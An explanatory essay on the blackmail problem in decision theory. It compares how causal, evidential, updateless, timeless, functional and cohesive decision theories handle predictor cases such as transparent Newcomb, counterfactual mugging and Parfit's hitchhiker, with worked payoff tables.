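# The blackmail problem in decision theory, and whether one procedure can solve it together with the problems updateless decision theory solves

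## What is the blackmail problem?

The blackmail problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Someone who can predict an agent's behaviour considers threatening the agent, and makes the threat only if he expects it to work. An agent that would give in therefore faces threats that a reliably stubborn agent never does. Yet once a threat has arrived, the agent does better by giving in than by holding out. The puzzle is which of these two facts should determine what a rational agent does.

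*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version called counterfactual blackmail. A computer program has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher, known for his honesty and his skill at predicting how such programs behave, gets hold of its source code. He has also written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the program at least 150 million dollars each. Once deployed, the virus would lie dormant for a day, during which the program could stop it only by paying him 100 million dollars. He would send the program a demand for the money, with proof that he had deployed the virus. But he is very averse to risk, so he will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

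The dormant virus matters more than it may seem to, because it spares the researcher a second decision. An ordinary blackmailer whose victim refuses must still choose whether to carry out a threat that may hurt him too, and the victim may doubt that he will. Here the crash follows automatically from non-payment. The researcher's honesty closes the other escape, the suspicion that he might take the money and let the crash happen anyway. The program faces a bare choice between two known losses. In millions of dollars, and taking the 150 as exact, the possible results are these:

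| What happens | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher does not deploy the virus | 0 | 0 |
| He deploys it and the agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| He deploys it and the agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

The last row explains the researcher's caution. If he cared only about his average payoff, he would deploy whenever he thought payment more than 60 per cent likely, since 100p − 150(1 − p) is positive for any probability p above 0.6. He is risk-averse, so he wants better odds than that. He is also a *responsive* blackmailer, one who threatens only agents that he predicts will pay. The case depends on this, because a reputation for refusing doesn't help against a blackmailer who sends threats whatever the agent would do.

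He is also a *predictor*, someone who forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein make him a perfect predictor for simplicity, but they note that problems of this kind also arise when the forecasts are merely good. He forecasts what the agent would do if the virus were released. If he predicts refusal, he doesn't release it, so the situation he considered never happens. The post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses the term "counterfactual predictor" for someone who can forecast what an agent would do in a situation that may never happen.

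### Paying once the virus is out

Most theories of rational choice start from expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility need not be proportional to money. *Decision Theory FAQ* (lukeprog and crazy88, 2013) gives the example of a person with no money who values one million dollars at 1,000 and three million at only 1,500. That person does better to take a sure million (1,000) than an even chance of three million or nothing (750). In the blackmail case, we can safely count each million dollars as one unit of utility, so the table above can also serve as a table of utilities.

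Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common rule in a form that shows where the rival theories part ways. In slightly simplified notation, the agent should pick the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, x stands for everything the agent has observed, and U(o) is the utility of the outcome. The theories quarrel over the little word "if".

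*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the act, so the agent chooses the act that it would be happiest to learn it had performed. In *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, and holds fixed everything that the act cannot cause. To compute those effects, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a method from Judea Pearl's work on causation. They draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cut the arrows that lead into the act, set the act to the option being evaluated, and recalculate only what lies downstream of it.

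In the graph for the blackmail case, the agent's source code affects the researcher's prediction, which affects his decision about the virus. The source code also affects, by a separate path, whether the agent pays. The agent's loss depends on whether the virus has been released and whether the agent pays.

Now suppose an agent that follows CDT has received the proof and the demand. It takes the deployment as given because it has observed it. To compare its options, it cuts the arrow from its source code to its payment and sets the payment first to "pay" and then to "refuse". The prediction and the deployment are upstream of the payment, so neither setting changes them. Paying results in −100. Refusing sets off the virus and results in −150, so the agent pays.

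That comparison involves no uncertain quantities, so the answer is hard to change. Several philosophers have tried to repair CDT in other awkward cases by letting the agent reconsider midway, given what it finds itself inclined to do. Reconsidering doesn't help here, because the virus is already out and 100 is less than 150 whatever the agent believes about its own inclinations.

But the researcher has the agent's code and can work through the same reasoning beforehand. He becomes sure that the agent will pay, deploys the virus and collects 100 million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein find this unsatisfactory because he would have left the agent alone if it were one that refuses to pay, and it would have lost nothing.

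EDT also pays, even though it takes account of correlations that CDT ignores, and in this case agents that refuse tend to be left in peace. Like CDT, EDT has the agent condition on what it has seen. Given that the virus is out, the agent loses 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses. Refusing might otherwise have been evidence that there was probably no virus, but the agent has already seen proof of one.

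EDT has a small technical problem when the researcher is infallible. He then never deploys the virus against an agent that would refuse, so refusing after deployment has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT so that it leaves acts of probability zero out of the comparison. Payment is then the only act left, so the agent pays. If the researcher has even a minute chance of error and the agent is slightly unsure what it will do, EDT can compare both acts, and it values paying at −100 and refusing at −150.

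So the two theories agree, though EDT has a reputation for being easy to manipulate through the news an agent receives. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a second case, evidential blackmail. It uses the same sums of money as the first case and is easily confused with it, but it involves no virus. The agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent 150 million dollars. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the agent a letter asking for 100 million dollars in exactly two circumstances: there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there is a scandal and he predicts that the agent will refuse. He explains all this in the letter.

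An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying implies that there is no scandal and it loses 100 million dollars, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot cause or prevent a scandal. Averaged over cases with and without a scandal, the refuser loses 0.6 million dollars (150 million, 0.4 per cent of the time). The payer loses about 100.2 million, because it suffers the scandal just as often and also pays 100 million in the other 99.6 per cent of cases.

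The letter is not a threat, since the researcher will do nothing to an agent that ignores it, and CDT correctly refuses to pay because payment would accomplish nothing. In the virus case, paying really does save the agent 50 million dollars compared with refusing. CDT makes no mistake about the effects of paying in that situation, but the agent is hurt because the researcher could foresee its reasoning.

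### Refusing before it is out

Suppose the choice comes earlier, before the researcher has the source code, and is about what sort of agent to build. If a builder who follows CDT builds an agent that pays, the researcher will read the code, predict payment and deploy the virus, and she will lose $100 million. If she builds one that refuses, he will predict refusal and do nothing, so she will lose nothing. Her choice of design causes the prediction, so under CDT she builds the agent that refuses. For the same reason, a CDT agent that knew someone was about to steal its code would pay up to $100 million for a way to bind itself to refuse. EDT yields the same preference at this stage, because an agent that has not yet seen a virus would find it good news to learn that it is one that refuses.

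The builder compares policies. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The agent might observe a demand backed by a live virus, or it might observe nothing unusual. Nobody would wire 100 million dollars to a stranger in the second situation, so only two policies need comparing, "pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened". Against this researcher, the first is worth −100 and the second is worth 0. Under the second policy, the agent would lose 150 if it ever had to refuse a threat, but a perfect responsive blackmailer never threatens an agent with that policy.

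CDT thus recommends building an agent that does not follow CDT. Soares and Fallenstein call a theory with this property unstable under reflection. They use a further variant, retro blackmail, to argue that a CDT agent cannot always fix this by rewriting its own code to become a refuser. In this variant, the researcher first obtains a copy of the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides about the virus. He knows about this chance, and his forecast accounts for it by working out from the original code how the agent will use it.

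An agent that took the chance to become a refuser would be safe, because the blackmailer could deduce from its old code that it would do so. But the CDT agent reasons that the blackmailer already has his copy of the code, and that nothing it does to itself now can change what he infers from that copy. If the copy shows that the agent will pay, the virus is coming regardless, and a patch that forces the agent to refuse would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. So it declines the patch. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent quite certain that the virus is coming would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch. A CDT agent makes itself a refuser only while doing so can still causally affect the prediction.

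### Two standpoints on one choice

None of this refutes CDT by itself. A defender can say that which act is best now and which kind of agent fares best are separate questions, and that a theory of rational choice has to answer only the first. *Decision theory and “winning”* (lukeprog and crazy88, 2012) describes a similar defence that the philosopher James Joyce gave for another problem with a predictor. On Joyce's view, someone who wishes they had been the other type of person is wishing for that person's options, not criticising the choice they made among their own. In the virus case, the agent that pays may well envy the refuser, but it is envying a situation with no virus, and paying was still the better of its own two options.

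Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a version with human characters, in which Stormy may blackmail Donald. Once she has made the threat, Donald does better to pay, although he would have done better still if he had been known to refuse blackmail. Schwarz treats the story as an example of the standard view that it can sometimes be better to be irrational. Soares and Fallenstein agree about the payoffs in a case with the same structure, but conclude that the theory that recommends paying has picked the wrong act.

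*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* retells the case as a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist predicts whether a company will pay before he goes to the expense of hacking it. The paper says that critics of refusal judge only the branch in which the attack has happened, while defenders judge the policy across all the branches, and that the word "rational" does not decide between the two approaches. This seems to describe the dispute correctly, but it leaves open whether anything else decides between them, and whether an agent that judges by policy can do so by a general rule.

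The difficulty is finding a general rule, since it would be easy to add "never pay blackmailers" to CDT as a special clause. A predictor can also be generous. For example, a driver might rescue a stranded traveller only if she foresees that he will pay her once he is safe, and in that case an agent that predictably pays does better than one that doesn't. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which has the agent choose the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held before any observation, arose from cases like this, in which a predictor rewards a costly choice. In both kinds of case, the agent is asked for money after the predictor has acted. A satisfactory procedure has to make the agent pay the driver and refuse to pay the researcher, using the same principle for both.

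## Which problems does updateless decision theory already solve?

The builder in the blackmail case compared two policies in advance and chose the better one. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) has an agent make that comparison itself, even in the middle of a situation, when it is too late for anyone to build it differently. Wei Dai proposed the theory in 2009 in a LessWrong forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it got its name later.

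### The procedure

An agent that follows UDT goes through four steps:

1. It lists its policies, one for every way of assigning actions to the observations it might make.
2. For each policy, it works out how probable each outcome would be if it followed that policy. It uses only the beliefs it held before it observed anything, which philosophers call its *prior*.
3. It computes each policy's expected utility from these probabilities and picks the policy with the highest.
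4. It looks up the action that this policy assigns to the observation it has in fact made, and performs it.

In symbols, the value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(o if π) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o and P is the prior. If π* is the policy with the highest value and the agent has observed x, it performs π*(x). In the rule that CDT and EDT share, x stood inside the probability, so everything the agent had seen shaped its estimate of what each act would bring. Here x only tells the agent which line of its chosen policy to read. The number of policies grows quickly (two actions after each of ten observations give 1,024), but the cases below need four at most.

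Soares and Fallenstein call such theories "updateless" because the agent picks a policy before it updates on its observations. Updating means revising one's probabilities in light of evidence, usually by setting the probability of whatever the evidence rules out to zero and rescaling the rest. An agent that doesn't update can still take evidence into account, and Dai gives an example to show this.

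An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one without replacement. A program observes the draws and, before each one, must state the probability that the next ball is red. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. A policy here assigns a probability to every possible history of draws. The policy with the best average score under the prior always states the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. A program that updated in the ordinary way would give the same probabilities.

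The agreement has a general explanation. Suppose that what the agent would do after observing x affects neither the probability of observing x nor the payoffs after any other observation. The value of a policy then splits into separate pieces, one for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × EU(π(x); x)

Each P(x) is now a fixed weight, so the agent does best overall by choosing the best action after each observation separately, as an agent that updates does. UDT can recommend something different only where the supposition fails. A predictor makes it fail by acting on what the agent would do in a situation that he can bring about, prevent or reward.

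Dai considered an agent that is a computer program with access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. To choose an output Y, the agent treats the universe as a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it, and works out how that larger program would unfold if S returned Y on input X. The choice also determines the output of any other code that must agree with S, which may include a predictor's model of the agent. The calculation therefore covers everything that follows from S returning Y on input X, not only the effects of a physical act.

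In this first version, the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. A comment under the post suggested asking instead what the entry for X would be if the program's creator had filled in a giant table with the best output for every possible input. A follow-up post in February 2010 fixed a bug in the original version by having the agent optimise its whole strategy.

The difference matters when the right response to one observation depends on the response to another. For example, suppose two copies of an agent, one in a red room and one in a green room, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither button is better in the red room until the button for the green room is fixed, and choosing a complete table of responses fixes both at once.

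UDT has gaps that its supporters admit. Dai did not specify how a program should form beliefs about what follows from its own output, and used a placeholder he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The researcher Vanessa Kosoy said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that nobody had ever fully formalised the theory. In a comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalled that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody yet knew how long the open problems would remain unsolved.

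The procedure also makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation the agent might meet, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. These limits matter little in the stylised cases below, because each description lists the situations and states how the prediction depends on the policy.

### Timeless, functional and cohesive theories

Like UDT, Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT), which he set out in 2010, treats an agent as choosing the output of a computation. In their FAQ, lukeprog and crazy88 explain this idea with two perfect replicas of a person in identical rooms. Each replica makes its own decision, but both run the same computation, so a TDT agent chooses as if deciding for both.

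This changes the answer when the replicas face a prisoner's dilemma. If both confess, each serves ten years. If neither confesses, each serves two. If only one confesses, it serves one year and the other serves 25. A CDT agent confesses because that shortens its own sentence whatever the other does. A TDT agent reasons that its replica will make the same choice, so it will serve either ten years or two, and it stays silent.

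TDT and UDT differ in the order of their steps. A TDT agent first updates on what it has observed, then asks which output of its computation would be best. The order makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither prisoner has observed anything relevant, but it matters in all three cases below.

Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function operates, including in a predictor's model of the agent. It does not hold its observation fixed. If a different output would have led the predictor to act differently, the agent imagines a world in which it never made the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation compares outputs for the observation received, as Dai's first version of UDT did, rather than complete policies. FDT and UDT recommend the same acts when only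 one response matters to the predictor.

Academic philosophy reached a very similar rule by another road. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that some situations simply exploit agents who cannot bind themselves to a future course of action, and that this is no fault in the decision theory such agents follow. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the excuse. To say that an agent would have been fine if she could bind herself, he argues, is only to say that she would have been fine in some other situation. He then constructs a rule that does without binding: perform the act that you would have wanted to bind yourself to. He calls it *cohesive decision theory*, and its formula is

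CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. CS is a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, and ic and iu are her initial degrees of belief and initial utilities. The agent does what the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. This is UDT's formula in different notation, with one part left open. The colon in ic(w : CS) is a placeholder, and different readings of it give a causal and an evidential version of the theory.

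The choice of version matters when the prediction is very old. Meacham considers a predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. As in retro blackmail, an agent who reasons causally would decline to bind herself, because the forecast already exists. The causal version of cohesive decision theory therefore fails in the same way, since it prescribes what such an agent would have bound herself to do. The evidential version avoids this failure because the agent's strategy is evidence about the forecast. Dai's version avoids it because the forecast and the choice both depend on the output of the same computation, however long ago the predictor worked it out.

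Judging a choice by the disposition behind it is an older idea than any of these theories. David Gauthier held in the 1980s that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other disposition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* names him as the academic defender of this approach and Derek Parfit as its critic. Justin Fisher later offered a repaired version of Gauthier's view in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT, credits Gauthier, Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn with related ideas.

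Unlike Gauthier's theory, Meacham's does not require a plan, willpower or an earlier commitment. An agent can apply it, as she can apply UDT, even if she first hears of a problem after the predictor has acted.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The best-known problem involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque, and contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if he expected it to take both. He has already filled the boxes and left. A CDT agent takes both, since its choice cannot change what is in them. An EDT agent takes only B, since doing so is strong evidence that B contains the million. TDT and UDT agents also take only B, because the predictor's model of them must produce the same choice as they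 do.

In the transparent-box version that the FAQ credits to Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw a million dollars in box B. He puts the money there if he expects the agent to take only B, and leaves B empty if he expects it to take both.

If an agent sees the million in box B, CDT recommends taking both boxes, since that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommends the same. In the opaque version, taking one box is evidence that box B contains the million, but an agent that can already see the money gets no further evidence about it from its choice. An agent that sees an empty box B also takes both boxes, for $1,000 instead of nothing. The predictor foresees these choices and leaves box B empty, so CDT and EDT agents both leave with $1,000.

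TDT also loses its advantage when the boxes are transparent. The FAQ works out TDT's answer only for opaque boxes, but the order of the theory's steps determines its answer for transparent ones. The agent first updates on the fact that box B is full. With that fixed, outputting "both" is worth $1,000 more than outputting "one", so the agent takes both boxes. To count the fact that the predictor ran the same computation, and so would have left the box empty if the output were "both", the agent would have to let its choice undo its observation, which updateless theories allow and TDT does not.

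A UDT agent starts from the four policies. The table gives the expected dollars for a perfect predictor and for one who forecasts correctly 99 per cent of the time:

| Policy | Perfect predictor | 99 per cent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone if it is full, both if it is empty | 1,000,000 | 990,010 |
| Take B alone in either case | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| Take both in either case | 1,000 | 11,000 |
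| Take both if B is full, B alone if it is empty | 0 | 10,010 |

The agent follows the first policy, so if it sees a million dollars in box B, it takes only that box and leaves the other thousand dollars. FDT recommends the same policy. The predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If it is right with probability q, the first policy is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), and always taking both boxes is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). The first is larger whenever q exceeds about 50.03 per cent.

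UDT's recommendation to an agent that sees an *empty* box depends on the predictor's exact rule. Meacham discusses an earlier version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to take one box. The rule doesn't specify whether the agent sees the box full or empty. An agent that would take one box if it saw the money and both if it didn't would make either prediction come true, and Meacham stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty for such an agent. Only an agent that takes one box whatever it sees gets the million, so a UDT agent that saw an empty box through some rare error would have to leave the $1,000 and get nothing. Meacham lists one-boxing in this case among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version of his own theory.

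Schwarz reports in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many of his students who favoured taking one box when it is opaque agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box when it is transparent. Few of them used EDT's reasoning. They argued that being committed to taking one box makes the predictor likely to fill it, which is an argument about policies. Schwarz does not accept their conclusion. He thinks an agent who had bound herself in advance might take one box, but she would by then be carrying out a plan, not making a rational decision.

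### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent-box case, the agent that gives up $1,000 can see the million it is about to take home. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009), an agent that pays gets nothing in return. A trustworthy predictor tells the agent that he tossed a fair coin and it came up tails, and he asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, he would have given the agent $10,000, but only if he had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The encounter has no other consequences.

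A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying costs $100 and causes nothing good. An EDT agent refuses because it already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence of a win. A TDT agent also refuses. The predictor modeled its computation, as in Newcomb's problem, but the agent has updated on tails and sees that it has nothing to gain from what the model shows. All three agents keep their $100, but they would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads.

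There are two policies to compare. Refusing is worth 0. Paying is worth

½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

so a UDT agent hands over the money. Dai's post contains the case as a short program with one branch for each side of the coin. The agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050 against the $100 that a refuser keeps in both. The program runs both branches whatever the agent has been told, and when the agent examines the branch it is not in, it finds there a prediction that depends on its answer. If the predictor is right with probability q about payers and refusers alike, paying remains the better policy as long as q is above 50.5 per cent.

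The FAQ concedes that refusing intuitively seems right here, but argues in reply that rational agents often lose in particular cases, as when someone makes a good bet and loses. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because someone who loses a bet agreed to it beforehand, while this agent hears about the coin only after it has landed. The agent had no earlier occasion to commit itself, so even a CDT agent with an unlimited ability to bind itself would have had no reason to do so unless it had somehow anticipated the offer.

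The answer also depends on which beliefs count as the prior. If the agent's prior probability of tails is t, the policy of paying is worth 10,000(1 − t) − 100t, which is positive only if t is below about 99 per cent. An agent whose prior already included a clear observation that the coin landed tails would therefore refuse.

Meacham faces the same question about the function ic in his formula. He finds it arbitrary to use the beliefs a person began life with, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions a third possibility, the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. These readings probably give the same probabilities for a fair coin, but they might differ on other things a predictor could bet on.

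*Embedded Agency* gives an equivalent game without the mysterious stranger. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob, who is good at reasoning about how she plays. She wants him to think the card is low, so when it is low, she gains by showing it. But if she shows her low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low cards too, and give up that gain. Many card players would recognise this policy, even if they would never pay Nesov's stranger. *Embedded Agency* presents UDT as a theory that can keep secrets in this game.

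### Parfit's hitchhiker

The stranded traveller problem comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 work. The traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He offers her a great reward if she takes him home, but he can pay it only once they arrive. Whenever he lies, a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He never does what will be worse for him, so he knows he will keep the money once he is safe. The driver can tell that he won't pay, so she leaves him there.

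Parfit gives no figures, so suppose that rescue is worth $1 million to the traveller, the reward is $1,000 and being left in the desert is worth $0. Once he is home, a CDT traveller compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and keeps the money. An EDT traveller also keeps it, because he already knows that he is safe and would learn nothing new by paying. A TDT traveller takes account of having arrived before he considers what to do, so he keeps it too. The driver foresees that each of these travellers would keep the money, and drives on. A UDT traveller compares a policy of paying, worth $999,000, with a policy of keeping the money, worth $0, and chooses to pay. The driver foresees this and takes him home.

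With these figures, the problem is almost exactly Newcomb's with transparent boxes, but with $1,000 subtracted from each payoff. Taking both boxes when B is empty corresponds to being stranded ($0), taking only B when it is full corresponds to being rescued and paying ($999,000), and taking both when B is full corresponds to being rescued and keeping the money ($1,000,000). The required accuracy is therefore the same as before, so paying is the better policy even if the driver judges faces only slightly better than chance.

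Parfit's hitchhiker is useful because it requires only a bad liar and an observant driver, while Newcomb's problem can seem to depend on a being with impossible powers. It is also the case in which CDT comes closest to succeeding. A CDT traveller still in the desert would bind himself to pay if he could, because the driver has not yet judged whether he will. He is left there only because he has no way to bind himself. A UDT traveller doesn't need one, because when he gets home and decides whether to pay, he makes the same calculation he would have made in the desert.

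The three cases break the condition under which UDT and ordinary updating agree, but in two different ways. In the transparent-box problem and the hitchhiker's, the agent's response to an observation changes how likely the observation is. An agent that would take only one box is more likely to see that box full, and a traveller who would pay is more likely to reach home. In counterfactual mugging, the probability of tails is one half whatever the agent would do, but the agent's response to tails changes what it receives on heads. In all three cases, the agent gives up money after observing something and gains nothing from that point on by doing so. It gives up the money because its policy of doing so changed what the predictor did.

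## Why do updateless theories refuse to pay a blackmailer?

An updateless agent that has just received the researcher's demand makes the same comparison as the builder. A policy of paying is worth −100 million dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. It uses the proof of deployment only to find which entry of its policy applies.

A perfect predictor would never send this agent a demand, but Soares and Fallenstein suggest a way to understand its refusal. To make his forecast, the researcher has to work out how the agent would reason when faced with a live virus. The agent therefore acts as if it couldn't tell whether it is facing a real virus or is only part of his forecast. If it is part of the forecast, its refusal keeps the researcher from releasing the virus.

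They also give a more general reason for choosing policies instead of acts. An agent that chooses policies can always behave exactly as an updating agent would, if that is the best policy, but an updating agent can't always behave as an agent that chooses policies would. So wherever the two methods lead to different acts, the agent that chooses policies does better on average, judged by the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

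### When refusing is the better policy

Perfect prediction makes refusal look free. A real blackmailer will sometimes misjudge his victim and threaten someone who won't pay. Suppose that he demands D and that a victim who refuses suffers harm H. He threatens agents that would pay with probability r, and agents that would refuse with probability q. If payment always averts the harm, then

EU(pay) = −rD

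EU(refuse) = −qH

and refusing is the better policy when qH < rD.

An agent that has updated on the threat ignores q and r because it already knows that the blackmailer has threatened it. It compares D with H and pays if D is smaller, which blackmailers generally ensure.

Dividing both sides by rH gives q/r < D/H. The left side is the rate at which refusers receive threats divided by the rate for payers, and the right side is the demand as a fraction of the harm. In the virus case, that fraction is 100/150, or two thirds. If the researcher always threatened payers, refusing would be the better policy as long as he threatened refusers less than two thirds of the time, so the updateless agent would refuse even if he were a very poor judge of programs.

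The virus case is unusual in this respect because the researcher demands so much. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version with a small demand, which they call mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer has a program that will publish information incriminating both her and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Like the researcher, she starts the program only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

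An FDT agent that receives the blackmailer's letter imagines two situations. In one, its decision function outputs "pay" when a letter arrives, so a letter almost certainly arrives and the agent loses $1,000. In the other, the function outputs "refuse", so a letter almost certainly doesn't arrive. The agent prefers the second, so it refuses. UDT also refuses, since only one response matters to the blackmailer.

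Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. She always threatens payers, but with probability 0.0009 she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 × 0.0009, or $900 on average, against the payer's certain $1,000, so refusing is still better. The advice flips when the two losses are equal, at an error rate of 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent:

| Chance that a refuser gets a letter | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's loss | Better policy |
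|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares say their agent pays at an error rate of 0.011 per cent. That rate doesn't fit their amounts, as the first row shows, and they probably meant 0.11 per cent.

At an error rate of 0.09 per cent, the policy of refusing saves $100 on average, but nine refusers in every 10,000 get a letter, know that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and lose a million dollars by refusing anyway. Schwarz would call this a case in which it is better to be irrational. Updateless theories contain no rule against paying blackmailers. They recommend refusal when it loses less on average, and a small change in the amounts can reverse the advice. For example, if the blackmailer in the second row lowered her demand from $1,000 to $800, a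 refuser would still lose $900 on average and a payer would lose only $800, so the updateless agent would pay.

The predictor can be far less accurate in cases where it rewards a costly choice. With transparent boxes, the agent gives up $1,000 for a chance at a million, which is worthwhile if the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. An agent who refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail risks a million to save $1,000. If the blackmailer is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers, refusing is the better policy only if she is right more than about 99.9 per cent of the time.

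However, her overall accuracy matters less than her caution. Suppose she threatens only half of the agents that would pay, but just one in 10,000 of those that would refuse. She isn't a very accurate predictor, because she misses many of the payers. But a payer now loses $500 on average and a refuser only $100, so refusing is clearly better. Both stories make the blackmailer afraid of a refusal because this fear keeps q small. Without it, an agent facing such a modest demand would have little reason to refuse.

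An FDT agent holding the letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, by the agent's own reasoning, an FDT agent that allowed such a switch would be one that pays, and so would receive more letters. CDT agents do want to change themselves when they expect blackmail, which raises the question of whether they could reach the updateless answer on their own.

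### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

In retro blackmail, the researcher studies the agent's original source code. A CDT agent turns down a patch that would make it refuse to pay, because the patch can't change what the researcher learns from the original code.

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy to work out whether a CDT agent would repair itself if it started early enough, and what it would become. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1, and someone copies it at time 2. Each of the two resulting agents may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4.

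At time 1, CDT recommends that the agent change itself to cooperate with its copy. Copying will carry the change into both players, so the change causes each to get 2 instead of 1. If the agent hasn't changed by time 3, CDT recommends that it stay as it is. The agent wants the same things at both times, but by time 3 the other player is a separate machine, so the agent can no longer make it cooperate by changing itself. Defecting then earns one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

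A CDT agent that foresees this will want to change how its later selves reason. At any time t, it would like to replace itself with a successor that always follows the policy that would have been best to adopt at t, counting all the policy's effects, including those on anyone who examines the agent after t. This successor does well against any predictor who begins his work after t. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor studied it after t, and it refuses to pay the blackmailer with the virus if he stole its code after t. It still does badly in problems that began before t.

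A CDT agent can never modify itself early enough to escape retro blackmail. The researcher studies the agent's original code, and nothing the agent does can causally change that code, because the agent can't act until the code exists. So it would turn down the patch even if the offer came before the researcher had obtained the code, and any successor it designed would pay him too. Soares and Fallenstein warn more broadly that anyone who has the agent's original code can put the agent in a problem that, according to CDT, began before the agent could do anything about it.

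### Why choosing a policy is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein consider a modified version of CDT that chooses policies, as UDT does, but still evaluates them by their causal effects. It refuses to pay in the original virus case, where the choice of policy comes before the prediction and helps to cause it, but it pays in retro blackmail.

Let p be the probability the agent gives to the hypothesis that the researcher's model of it pays. The model derives from the original code, so under a causal evaluation p stays the same whichever policy the agent considers. In millions of dollars, a policy of paying is then worth −100p and a policy of refusing is worth −150p, so paying is better for every p above zero. In the refusal condition, the agent has set both q and r equal to p, so it only compares H with D. It therefore reaches the same answer as an agent that conditions on the threat, even though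 it chose its policy without doing so.

The hybrid lacks an account of logical dependence. The researcher's model and the agent run the same program, so they must reach the same conclusion about the patch, just as two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that understands this reasons that if it accepts the patch, the model accepts it too, and the researcher sees a refuser. If it declines, the model declines, and he sees a payer. The two probabilities therefore differ, with r at 1 and q at 0, so refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth −100.

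Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as a combination of two ideas: choosing policies, and evaluating them as if choosing the output of an algorithm wherever it runs. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently.

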